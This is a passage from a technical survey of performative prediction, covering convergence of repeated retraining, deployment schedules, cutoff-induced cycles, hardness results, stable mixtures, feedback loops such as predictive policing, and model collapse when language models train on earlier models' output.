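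Under greedy deployment, the bank deploys the model after every step. Each step then uses data produced under a model that is not yet stable, so its direction is slightly wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if ρ is below 1, this direction is on average less than 90 degrees from the one the stable model's data would give. The steps therefore still lead towards the stable model, and the error in direction shrinks as they approach it.

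Performativity has the same effect on the guarantee as reducing the curvature from γ to γ − εβ = γ(1 − ρ). In the long run, the guarantee requires a number of cases proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)², so at ρ = 0.95 it requires 400 times as many as when predictions have no influence.

Under lazy deployment, the bank takes many steps between deployments, so it almost fully retrains the model each time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues let the number of cases before the kth deployment grow in proportion to k^α, where the bank chooses α. The table shows how much each resource must increase, under their guarantees, to reduce the average squared distance from the stable model a hundredfold.

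| Schedule | Deployments | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 100 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 3 times as many | 300 times as many |

If δ is the target for the squared distance, the number of lazy deployments grows as 1/δ^(1/α), as in the 2020 paper. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner print 1/δ^α, which is inconsistent with their own formula for the number of cases. With α = 2, dividing δ by 100 would then require 10,000 times as many deployments but only 1,000 times as many cases. Deployments can't keep growing faster than cases as δ shrinks, because each deployment collects at least one case.

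Fewer deployments are better because each one takes technical work and makes people adapt to a new model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also aims to reduce the number of deployments.

These guarantees are upper limits, so they do not show which schedule works better in practice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared the two in simulations where the published estimate of an average shifts that average. Greedy deployment got closer to the stable model when this influence was weak, and lazy deployment got closer when it was strong. They saw the same pattern in the credit simulator, with greedy deployment ahead at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment well ahead at ε = 100.

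Neural networks do not have convex losses, so these guarantees do not apply to them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe weaker results for this case, in which training approaches a model whose risk has almost no slope on its own data. Small changes to such a model would barely improve its fit, but a very different model might fit the same data much better.

### Training on older data as well

Plain retraining discards the data from earlier rounds. Khorsandi and colleagues study methods that train on a weighted mix of data from several rounds. Using this mix does not change which models are stable.

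Averaging data from recent rounds can help a great deal when retraining overshoots. Suppose drivers react more strongly to the rainy-day forecast, so that each minute it adds to the normal time takes 0.9 minutes off the drive. The stable forecast is then about 36.3 minutes. After five rounds of retraining on only the latest data, a forecast that started at 42 minutes is still 3.4 minutes off. Retraining on the average of the last two rounds instead reduces the error to 0.7 minutes, because drives longer than the stable forecast in one round offset shorter drives in the other.

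When predictions are self-fulfilling, averaging can slow retraining down. In the coin example, the models approach the stable model from below, so including older data keeps them further from it. Training on the last two rounds gives 0.2, 0.22 and 0.242, compared with 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 for the latest data alone.

Khorsandi and colleagues prove their main result for a related setting, with its own version of the influence ratio, in which people react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. Plain retraining is certain to converge there only if the ratio is below 1, and averaging the last two rounds raises this limit to about 1.155. In the original setting, they prove that no mix of past data can guarantee a factor better than ρ/2 per round. At ρ = 0.95, this bound does not rule out cutting the 90 rounds to about seven, but they have not found a method that does so.

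They also tested the idea on a simulated credit-scoring problem, measuring how much a model's loss changed when deploying it shifted the data. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds. Using more rounds of data reduced it further, but by less each time, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the number of rounds used.

### Populations with memory

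The theorem also assumes that people finish reacting to each model before the bank collects its data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption by using a transition map. They look for a stable pair of a model and a distribution, where the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use.

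Memory can prevent retraining from settling. In one of their examples, every case has the same outcome y, and deploying model θ changes it to

1 + εy + εθ.

With squared loss, retraining sets θ to the latest outcome, so each new model equals 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. Suppose the first model and outcome are both 1. If ε = 0.4, the models go 1, 1.8, 2.44 and approach 5. If ε = 0.6, they go 1, 2.2, 3.64 and keep growing. The theorem for populations without memory would imply convergence even in the second case, because β and γ are equal and so ρ = 0.6.

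ε measures only the immediate reaction. With ε = 0.6, raising θ by 1 raises the next outcome by 0.6, but if the bank keeps the model in place, the outcome keeps rising until the total increase is 1.5. Waiting for the outcome to settle before each retraining therefore doesn't help, because θ still grows from 1 to 4 to 8.5 and so on. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges for populations with memory if ε is below 1/(1 + β/γ), which is 1/2 in this example.

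When that condition holds, a bank can either retrain every round or wait for people's behavior to settle before retraining. Brown and colleagues guarantee convergence in fewer total rounds if the bank retrains every round. Waiting can reduce the number of times the bank retrains, for instance when some groups hear about a new model later than others.

If half of the people react to the current model and half to the previous one, the bank's data are an equal mix of two rounds' reactions, just as if the bank had averaged its data on purpose, so the coin's models are again 0.2, 0.22, 0.242. People may also react gradually. If a quarter of the population updates its behaviour in each round, the coin's distance from the stable model falls to 0.8 times its previous value per round, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 21 rounds instead of 3.

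Farina and Perdomo drop all assumptions about how people respond and allow the data to depend on every model deployed so far. They call a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had lower loss on the data that appeared over the whole sequence. This is a weaker guarantee, because deploying a fixed model would have produced different data.

### Data that also change on their own

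Lee and Zrnic extend the theorem to data that respond only partly to the model. If the model does not affect a share α of the data, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most

(1 − α)ρ.

If ρ is 1.5 and the model does not affect 40% of the data, this factor is 0.9. Retraining therefore still moves towards the stable model, even though ρ alone is too high for the original theorem to apply.

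The stable model moves whenever the data change for reasons other than the model's influence. If it moves by at most s per round, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most c, the retrained model ends up within about s/(1 − c) of it. This limit is 2s if c = 0.5 and 20s if c = 0.95. Strong influence therefore makes ordinary drift harder to follow, even when retraining would settle without drift.

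Lee and Zrnic illustrate both effects in a simulation based on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They measured how much the deployed risk exceeded the risk of the stable model in each round, then added up these differences. When the outside data stayed fixed, a larger outside share reduced the total, because less of the data responded to the model. When the outside data jumped at random in every round, a larger share increased the total, because retraining fitted each model to outside data that the next jump had already replaced.

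## Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The guarantee that retraining settles assumes that the data change gradually as the model changes. A decision with a cutoff can break this assumption. Suppose a clinic treats every patient whose predicted risk of an illness is at least 1/2. Suppose also that all its patients have identical records, treatment always prevents the illness, and everyone who goes untreated falls ill. If we write 1 for illness and 0 for health, each patient's outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

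Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced this response, without the medical story, as an example with no stable model. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. When the clinic forecasts 0, it treats nobody and everybody falls ill, so the retrained model forecasts 1. The clinic then treats everybody, nobody falls ill, and the next forecast is 0 again.

### Where cutoffs cause cycles

Retraining can cycle even if the treatment is imperfect. Suppose that 60% of untreated patients fall ill and 20% of treated ones do. If the clinic's cutoff for treatment lies between those rates, retraining alternates between forecasts of 60% and 20%. A clinic that wants to bring its patients below an acceptable level of risk would naturally put the cutoff there. With a cutoff of 70%, a forecast of 60% would be stable, because the clinic would treat nobody and 60% would fall ill. With a cutoff of 10%, the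 clinic would treat everyone, and a forecast of 20% would be stable.

When predictions are self-fulfilling, a cutoff can instead create two stable predictions. Suppose a bank charges a high interest rate to anyone whose predicted default risk is at least 50%, and that 60% of borrowers default at the high rate and 20% at the normal one. Predictions of 60% and 20% are then both stable, and retraining stays at whichever it reaches first.

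*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites studies from medicine, education and online search in which outcomes jump at a threshold. In the clinic, the jump would disappear if doctors used different cutoffs from one another. If their cutoffs are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, raising the forecast θ within that range gradually increases the share of patients treated, and the illness rate is 1.4 − 2θ. A stable forecast now exists at about 0.467, but the influence ratio ρ is 2, so retraining moves the forecast away from it. A forecast that starts at 0.46 goes to 0.48, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.36, and then alternates between 0.6 and 0.2 as before.

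The clinic can still find the stable forecast by narrowing the range that contains it. A forecast of 0.4 is too low, because 60% fall ill, and 0.5 is too high, because 40% do. The stable forecast must lie between them, and each further trial at the midpoint halves the range. This works because the model has only one parameter, so any wrong forecast is either too high or too low, whereas a model with many parameters can be wrong in many directions at once.

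### Searching with many parameters

Anagnostides and colleagues looked for a better method than retraining for finding stable models when ρ is 1 or more. They found one for ρ equal to 1. In that case, retraining a deployed model x gives a model G(x) that is at least as close to any stable model as x is. A team can therefore rule out every model closer to x than to G(x), deploy one from the remaining region and repeat.

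Suppose the outcome is always −θ, which makes ρ equal to 1 under squared loss. Starting from 0.5, retraining alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 forever. But the step from 0.5 to −0.5 implies that the stable model is at most 0, and the step back implies that it is at least 0, so it must be 0.

When ρ is above 1, retraining can move a model away from the stable one, as it did at the clinic, so the same comparison no longer rules anything out. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model is then PPAD-complete, even if the model only has to be approximately stable, the loss is squared, and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

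PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In one example, a large triangle is divided into many small ones, and every corner is coloured red, blue or green. The large triangle's own corners must have three different colours, and the points along each of its sides may have only the two colours at that side's ends. Any colouring that follows these rules produces at least one small triangle with corners of all three colours.

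This can be proved by treating every edge with one red end and one blue end as a door. A small triangle with all three colours has one door, and any other has two or none. Someone who enters from outside can keep walking through doors until they leave the large triangle or get stuck in a small triangle with only one door, which must have all three colours. The number of outside doors is odd, so at least one walk must end in a small triangle with all three colours.

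This proof also gives a way to find the small triangle, but the walk can be too long for anyone to finish, for example when a short computer program determines the colours and each side has 2¹⁰⁰ points. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class. Finding a stable model and finding a Nash equilibrium are both PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for either would give one for the other, but nobody knows such a method.

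### Turning a hard problem into a retraining problem

Anagnostides and colleagues' proof relies on the freedom to choose how people respond. Suppose that deploying θ always produces the single data point g(θ), and that the loss is half the squared distance between the model and the data point. The best fit is then g(θ) itself, so a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

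g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. The functions g and T have the same fixed points, so anyone who finds a stable model has solved the hard problem.

A small λ also keeps ρ close to 1. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most 3, g stretches them by at most 1 + 2λ, which is 1.02 for λ = 0.01. But g then moves each model only a hundredth as far as T does, so finding a model that T moves by at most 0.1 means finding one that retraining moves by at most 0.001.

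Finding a stable model can be hard even when the shifts are linear, because each parameter in this construction has to stay between 0 and 1. A parameter may end up at 0, at 1 or somewhere between them, which gives 3ᵈ possible combinations for d parameters. If the parameters could take any value, a stable model would be the solution to a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly.

The change at ρ = 1 is sharp. For a target error of ε, the hardness proof applies to problems with ρ up to about 1 + 68ε, or 1.068 for an error of 0.001. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite a method by Jelena Diakonikolas that works if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a small multiple of ε. Its running time grows as a power of 1/ε. If the excess is only about ε⁴, their own method is much faster, and its running time grows as a power of log(1/ε).

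PPAD-completeness concerns computing time, but a bank that doesn't know how borrowers respond also has to consider how many times it must deploy a model. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if a method learns only by submitting a model and receiving the retrained one, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. Both results concern the worst possible response, and neither shows that real borrowers respond that way. In the credit simulator, for example, retraining still settled when the sensitivity was far above the theorem's limit.

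### Regret and stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting an institution choose at random among several models. Such a random choice, or mixture, is stable if no single model does better on the data the mixture produces. They find a stable mixture using regret, a concept from online learning.

Suppose an institution deploys models θ₁ to θ_T in turn and observes one case after each deployment. Its regret is

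Regret(T) = total loss of the deployed models − total loss of the best single model,

where both totals use the same T cases. The best single model is the one that would have fitted those cases best in hindsight. The comparison ignores the fact that deploying it would have produced different cases.

A no-regret learner is a method whose average regret, Regret(T)/T, shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if an opponent sees each new model before choosing the next case. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an institution uses such a method and then picks one of its T models at random, with equal chances, the resulting mixture is stable with an expected error of at most Regret(T)/T. This means that no single model would have an average loss more than this amount below the mixture's on the data the mixture produces. The theorem holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps.

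The proof compares the mixture's data with the record of the T rounds. Deploying a model chosen at random from the mixture gives a case from D(θ₁), D(θ₂) or one of the others, with equal chances, and the record contains one case from each of these distributions. On average, then, the mixture's loss equals the learner's average loss in the record, and any fixed rival's loss on the mixture's data equals the rival's average loss in the record. In the record, the learner's average loss exceeds the rival's by at most the average regret, so the same bound holds on average for the mixture. Individual cases can be better or worse than expected by chance, but these errors average out to zero because each case is drawn afresh after its model is deployed. The argument holds even though people react to the latest model, because the no-regret guarantee applies even against an opponent who reacts to the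 learner.

In the original clinic, where treatment always works, fitting each forecast to all past outcomes is a no-regret method. Each forecast is then the average of the outcomes so far. The table starts with a forecast of 0.5.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.25 |
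| 6 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.36 |

Every other forecast is 0.5, and the rest approach 0.5 from below. Half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best fixed forecast for this record is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 in every round. The average regret is 0.119 after 10 rounds, 0.018 after 100 and 0.002 after 1,000. No mixture is exactly stable in this example, but the error can be made arbitrarily small.

Retraining on only the latest outcomes does not have this property. Its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 and are completely wrong every time, so its average loss is 1, while always forecasting 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes. Choosing at random among its forecasts is therefore far from stable.

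### How widely the result applies

When the loss is strongly convex, fitting to all past data is a no-regret method whose average regret shrinks roughly as log(T)/T. Gradient descent with a deployment after every case needs only a convex loss, but its bound on average regret shrinks more slowly, as 1/√T, so reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many rounds. Farina and Perdomo use the online Newton step method for squared loss and log loss, which usually aren't strongly convex at individual data points. This method recovers the faster rate up to a factor of d.

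The result also covers several companies whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation services. An earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues requires the squares of the companies' influence ratios to add up to less than 1. Three companies with ratios of 0.5 meet this condition, but four do not. Farina and Perdomo need no such limit as long as every company uses a no-regret method. However, the companies must randomly draw one past round together, and each must use its model from that round. If they drew rounds separately, they could combine models that were never used in the same round, and the guarantee would not apply.

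Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. The explanation is incomplete because the theorem covers a random choice among all past models, while a company normally deploys only its latest one. After a hundred rounds, the clinic's forecast hardly changes, but it still crosses the cutoff every round, so the clinic alternates between treating everyone and treating no one.

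### Reducing the number of deployments

Under the gradient-descent guarantee, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo therefore look for a method that collects many data points per deployment and needs far fewer deployments.

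The clinic can again carry out such a search by repeatedly halving the range of forecasts. It first deploys a forecast of 0.5. Nobody falls ill, so a lower forecast would fit better, and the clinic discards everything above 0.5. It then deploys 0.25, the middle of the remaining range. Everybody falls ill, so it discards everything below 0.25. The next three forecasts are 0.375, 0.438 and 0.469. Choosing between 0.469 and 0.5 with equal probability is stable to within 0.016. The clinic reaches this error after five deployments, while fitting to all past outcomes takes about 110 rounds.

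With many parameters, the slope of the loss on the new data shows which direction leads to a better fit, so each deployment rules out part of the remaining region. Once the region is small enough, every rival model improves by at most ε on the data from at least one deployed model. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then guarantees that the deployed models can be weighted so that no rival improves by more than ε on the weighted average. The institution can calculate these weights without further deployments.

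For d parameters and an error of ε, the method needs about

d × log(1/ε)

deployments. With 20 parameters and an error of 0.01, this is 92, although the formula omits constants and some smaller factors. The method saves deployments but not data. In general it needs about 1/ε² cases per deployment, which in total is more than gradient descent needs.

Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the error must be below about 1/d. They construct populations in which each deployment reveals only the height and slope of a hidden bowl-shaped function at one point. The function's height at the average model in a stable mixture must then be close to its minimum, so finding a stable mixture is at least as hard as finding a point near the bottom of the bowl. Earlier work showed how many such measurements are needed to find one in the worst case.

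The number of deployments still grows with the number of parameters, so a network with a billion weights would need billions of them. The method also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Farina and Perdomo show that this requirement matters even with a single parameter. In their example, the outcome always equals the forecast, and the loss is 1 minus the squared distance between them, so it is lower when they are farther apart. A deployed forecast therefore always gets the worst possible loss, 1. Every mixture of forecasts between 0 and 1 then has an error of at least 1/4.

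### When one model is enough

A mixture can sometimes be replaced by a single model. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a model that is stable with the same error. The mixture also has to meet a condition slightly stronger than stability, based on the slope of the loss, and their method can produce mixtures that meet it.

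This helps most when ρ is just below 1, because the number of rounds ordinary retraining can take grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, while the number of deployments in the new method does not depend on ρ. The new method also works when ρ is exactly 1, where no earlier method had a guarantee for finite samples.

Averaging can fail when the model's influence is stronger. At the clinic, the average of 0.5 and 0.469 is about 0.484. If the clinic gave this forecast to everyone, it would treat nobody, everybody would fall ill, and retraining would return a forecast of 1.

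### Living with a random choice

A stable mixture gives the clinic no reason to keep retraining, since no single forecast would fit its data noticeably better. But patients with identical records get different forecasts, and the forecast determines their treatment, so a patient who happens to get 0.5 stays healthy while one who gets 0.469 falls ill.

How the institution makes the random choice also matters. Farina and Perdomo describe a school district that draws a model for each prediction about a student. This produces the mixture's data if each student responds only to their own prediction. But drivers affect one another's travel times, so if a navigation service gave half of them one model and half another, the traffic could differ from what either model would cause alone. The service would instead have to draw one model for the whole town each day, and traffic would have to settle before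 the next draw.

A stable mixture, like a single stable model, can have a high deployed risk. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions would make stable solutions optimal.

At the clinic, the mixture's deployed risk is nearly as low as possible, but half of the patients fall ill. If the model always forecast 0.5, the clinic would treat everyone and nobody would fall ill, although the deployed risk would be 0.25, only slightly lower than the mixture's. This forecast is not stable, because a forecast of 0 best fits the resulting data on healthy patients, and a clinic that used that forecast would stop treating people.

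The mixture does provide the evidence to avoid this mistake. Chance decides which patients get treatment, so the clinic is in effect running a randomised trial. If it logged each patient's forecast and treatment, it could see that treatment prevents the illness. It would then have good reason to treat everyone, whatever the forecast.

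## Stable signals and training on model-generated data

People will watch a good video to some extent wherever a platform places it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that such an influence, which does not depend on the model, can determine where retraining ends up even if the model's own influence is much stronger. The contraction theorem covers only models whose influence ratio ρ is below 1.

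### Retraining with a penalty

Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes visitors will watch each video, and gives videos with high predictions better positions. Hardt assumes that the average watch time of a video is

a·f* + b·f,

where f is the platform's current prediction for that video and f* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality. The number a is the strength of the signal and b is the strength of the model's influence. (Hardt writes them as α and β.)

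The platform retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. For each video, it picks the number v with the lowest average of (v − watch time)² + δv². The slope of this average is zero when v equals the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so

f(t+1) = (a·f* + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ).

Setting f(t+1) equal to f(t) gives the fixed point, a·f*/(1 + δ − b). Each round multiplies the difference between f(t) and this point by b/(1 + δ), so retraining settles if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For any b, the platform can ensure this by choosing a large enough δ. The penalty here limits feedback, whereas engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting the quirks of its sample.

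In this example, video A has a quality of 10 and video B has a quality of 4. The platform starts with predictions in the wrong order, 2 minutes for A and 8 for B. The table shows two cases, both with a = 0.1.

| Times retrained | A and B, if b = 0.9 and δ = 0 | A and B, if b = 3 and δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 and 8.00 | 2.00 and 8.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 and 7.60 | 1.00 and 3.49 |
| 5 | 5.28 and 6.36 | 0.28 and 0.21 |
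| 7 | 6.17 and 5.91 | 0.25 and 0.12 |
| 20 | 9.03 and 4.49 | 0.25 and 0.10 |
| Limit | 10 and 4 | 0.25 and 0.10 |

With b = 0.9, the error falls by 10% per round, and A overtakes B in the seventh round. With b = 3, the predictions reach the right order sooner but have the wrong scale. People watch A for 1.75 minutes and B for 0.70, each seven times as long as predicted. The predictions are good enough for ranking videos but not for telling advertisers how long people will watch.

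Without the penalty, a platform with b = 3 would predict 607 minutes for A and 1,992 for B after five rounds. The unpenalised loss still has a stable model, but it predicts −0.5 minutes for A and −0.2 for B. Watch times can't be negative, and these predictions also put the videos in the wrong order. Hardt gives a formula for calculating this stable model from the penalised one, but when b is above 1, ranking videos by the result would put the worst first.

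These results are consistent with the proof that stable models can be hard to find when influence is strong. In Hardt's setting, the response is linear and predictions can take any value, so finding the stable model only requires solving a simple equation.

### Learning b from two rounds

The platform can work out b from any three consecutive models, because each change in its predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change. In the second case, the prediction for A goes from 2 to 1 to 0.571. The changes are −1 and −0.429, so b/(1 + δ) is 0.429. Since 1 + δ is 7, b is 3.

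The platform can then subtract its own influence from the outcomes. In the first round, the average watch time for A was 7 minutes, of which 3 × 2 = 6 came from the prediction and the remaining 1 came from the signal. The same calculation for B leaves 0.4 minutes. The platform therefore learns that A is better after two rounds of retraining, instead of the five it would need if it waited for the predictions to change order.

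This calculation assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. Suppose b is 0.9 and there is no penalty, but a holiday raises A's signal from 1 minute to 1.1 in the second round. The predictions for A are then 2, 2.8 and 3.62, so b appears to be 1.025, and the platform would wrongly conclude that its predictions would grow without limit. Hardt's formula averages over all videos, which reduces errors from changes to individual videos but not from a holiday that affects them all. Sampling error also affects the estimate, especially in later rounds, when the predictions change little.

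### Normalising for rankings

A platform that only needs a ranking doesn't need a penalty. After each round, it can instead divide every prediction by the root mean square of all the predictions, which leaves their order unchanged. Hardt proves that if visitors respond to these rescaled predictions, retraining approaches the stable signal's ranking for any positive b, unless it starts from exactly the opposite of the signal.

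The proof uses the angle between the predictions and the signal, which is zero when they differ only in scale. Each round adds the same amount of signal to predictions of a fixed size, which turns them towards the signal. This multiplies the tangent of half the angle by at most b/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 3, this factor is 0.968, so predictions that start out unrelated to the signal can take up to 75 rounds to come within 10 degrees of it. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality. The factor there is 0.9, so the same improvement takes up to 24 rounds.

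### When the assumptions fail

The stable signal is whatever attracts viewers regardless of the model's predictions, and it need not be quality. If a misleading title attracts clicks in any position, retraining will favour misleading titles. If there is no such signal, a platform that normalises will keep its first ranking forever, however arbitrary it was.

The model's influence may also differ between videos. Suppose b is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, perhaps because B's viewers mostly watch whatever is at the top of the page. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 for A and 4 for B, which is the wrong order. With δ = 9, they settle at 0.105 and 0.044, which is the right order. A large penalty helps here too because it makes the differences in b matter less.

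Hardt extends the results to some responses that are not linear. For example, the results hold when the log-odds of a click are linear in the prediction, if the platform trains with logistic loss. They also hold for more complicated curves, but the platform has to know the curve to choose a loss that matches it. Cutoffs remain a problem. At the clinic where treatment always works, a penalty of δ = 1.5 stops retraining from alternating between 0 and 1, and the forecast settles at 0.4. Because 0.4 is below the clinic's cutoff of 1/2, the clinic treats nobody, and everybody falls ill.

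Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. The model can make some videos a thousand times more common in the data than others without harm, because the best prediction for each video depends only on that video's own viewers. This requires a model flexible enough to fit each video separately, or one whose formula matches the true response. If the platform stops showing a video, it has no viewers whose responses could correct its prediction.

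### Predictive policing

Predictive policing can violate this assumption, because officers discover crimes only where they patrol. Suppose a city has one patrol and two districts. Each day, the patrol finds a crime with probability 0.6 if it goes to district A and 0.5 if it goes to B. The police choose the district at random, with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there.

If A has a share s of the recorded crimes, the police add an average of 0.6s crimes per day to A's record and 0.5(1 − s) to B's. A's record grows faster in proportion to its size, so A's share keeps rising towards 100%. A has only 55% of the crime but ends up with almost all of the patrols. If the two districts had equal crime rates and one recorded crime each at the start, A's long-run share would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%, depending only on where the first few patrols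 happened to go.

The loop runs away because the number of crimes the patrol discovers is the crime rate multiplied by the number of visits. The whole count therefore depends on the predictions, so there is no stable signal. Residents' own crime reports can provide one. If residents of each district report crimes at a tenth of the rate at which a patrol there would find them, A's share settles at about 73%. If they report at the same rate as a patrol, it settles at 57%, still above A's true share.

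The police could remove the remaining bias by dividing each crime that a patrol discovers by the probability of sending the patrol to that district. Crimes discovered in the less frequently patrolled district then count for more, and A's share of the weighted record approaches 55%. This works only if both districts always have some chance of being patrolled.

### Language models that learn from earlier models

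A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and it can generate text by repeatedly choosing a next word according to its predictions. When people publish this text, later models may train on it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early warning about this loop. It defines model collapse as a process in which models trained on their predecessors' output represent the original data less and less accurately. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output may vary little and barely resemble the original data.

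They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When they kept a random 10%, performance degraded only slightly.

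Companies keep old internet data when they train new models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when each model's output replaced the earlier text, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

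They also proved a version of this result for linear models. If one round of training adds 1 unit of squared error, replacing the data every round adds 100 units after 100 rounds. If data accumulate instead, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total and add about 1/i² units, so the sum never exceeds about 1.64. More data alone does not keep the error bounded. If each round replaces the data with an entirely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the sum reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps growing.

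*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. This dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. In one image experiment, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

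### How fast fresh data correct a model

Hardt treats human-written text as the stable signal. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the new model's predictions are 0.1 times the human frequencies plus 0.9 times the old predictions. This is the video platform's equation with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so the remaining error after t rounds is 0.9^t of the original, or about half after seven rounds.

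The share of fresh data can shrink over time, but not too quickly. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the error, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove more than half of it.

If developers keep all old data and 10% of each new batch is fresh, the error falls much more slowly, roughly as t^(−0.1). Each new batch is a smaller share of the growing pool than the one before, so it changes the model less. To halve the error, the total number of rounds has to grow about 1,024-fold.

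Accumulation looks harmful in Hardt's analysis and helpful in that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because they address different problems. Hardt asks how quickly fresh data correct a model that starts out wrong, and old synthetic text slows this correction. If the initial pool were already correct, there would be no error to remove. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with good data and ask whether later rounds make them worse.

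### Why rare cases disappear

Hardt's language-model results assume unlimited data in every round, so a model trained only on its predecessor's text learns exactly the same frequencies. With finite data, some rare words are missing from the sample by chance. A word that makes up one in 10,000 words has a 37% chance of not appearing in a text of 10,000 words. A model that simply counts words would then give it a probability of zero, so it would not appear in any later generation's text. After ten generations, each trained on 10,000 words from the one before, the word has disappeared in about 84% of cases. Its average frequency across all cases is still one in 10,000, because it becomes more common where it survives.

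Averages over many runs can hide this loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that these averages give developers little guidance, because a developer normally trains only one line of models, and a single line can be certain to lose all its diversity.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss with simple models that predict each word from the previous two. The first generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from either Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The table shows what share of the rare words in that training text (those outside the book's 1,000 most common) remained after 12 generations.

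| Training data in each generation | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only text from the previous model | 20% | 18% |
| 10% fresh text | 49% | 47% |
| 30% fresh text | 75% | 73% |
| 50% fresh text | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 100% |

A calculation based only on chance sampling, with nothing fitted to the results, matched these shares to within one percentage point. Fresh text therefore stops the decline but doesn't restore everything. Keeping all text preserves every word, but synthetic text can still swamp those words. Even with all text kept, perplexity on the original authors' writing rose by 30 to 40%.

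When Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, the model kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations without fresh data, more than the 33% expected from chance sampling. Each generation started again from Meta's pretrained model, which probably supplied some of the missing words. When Le filtered the generated text to keep only the half that the model itself rated most likely, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. Rare facts can also disappear in a single step. *AFCS* (2026) finds that when developers use a model to rewrite source texts as training data, the new versions often omit dates, list entries and less prominent people or places.

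Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose rare data, though how much is unknown. In the simplest sampling model, total collapse to a single outcome takes a number of generations proportional to the amount of data, so with internet-scale data developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. Words that appear only a few times in each training set can disappear much sooner.

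Some dramatic experimental results may have another cause, the reuse of random seeds. A seed is the starting value from which a program generates the random numbers that a language model uses to choose words. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that using one seed for every text in every generation favours the same words each time, and training then reinforces them. In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. With a new seed for each generation, the share ended at 95%. When each text had its own seed, five of the eight models they tested drifted slowly, but three still became incoherent. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published study of collapse but did not establish how much it affected that study's results.

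### Where fresh data come from

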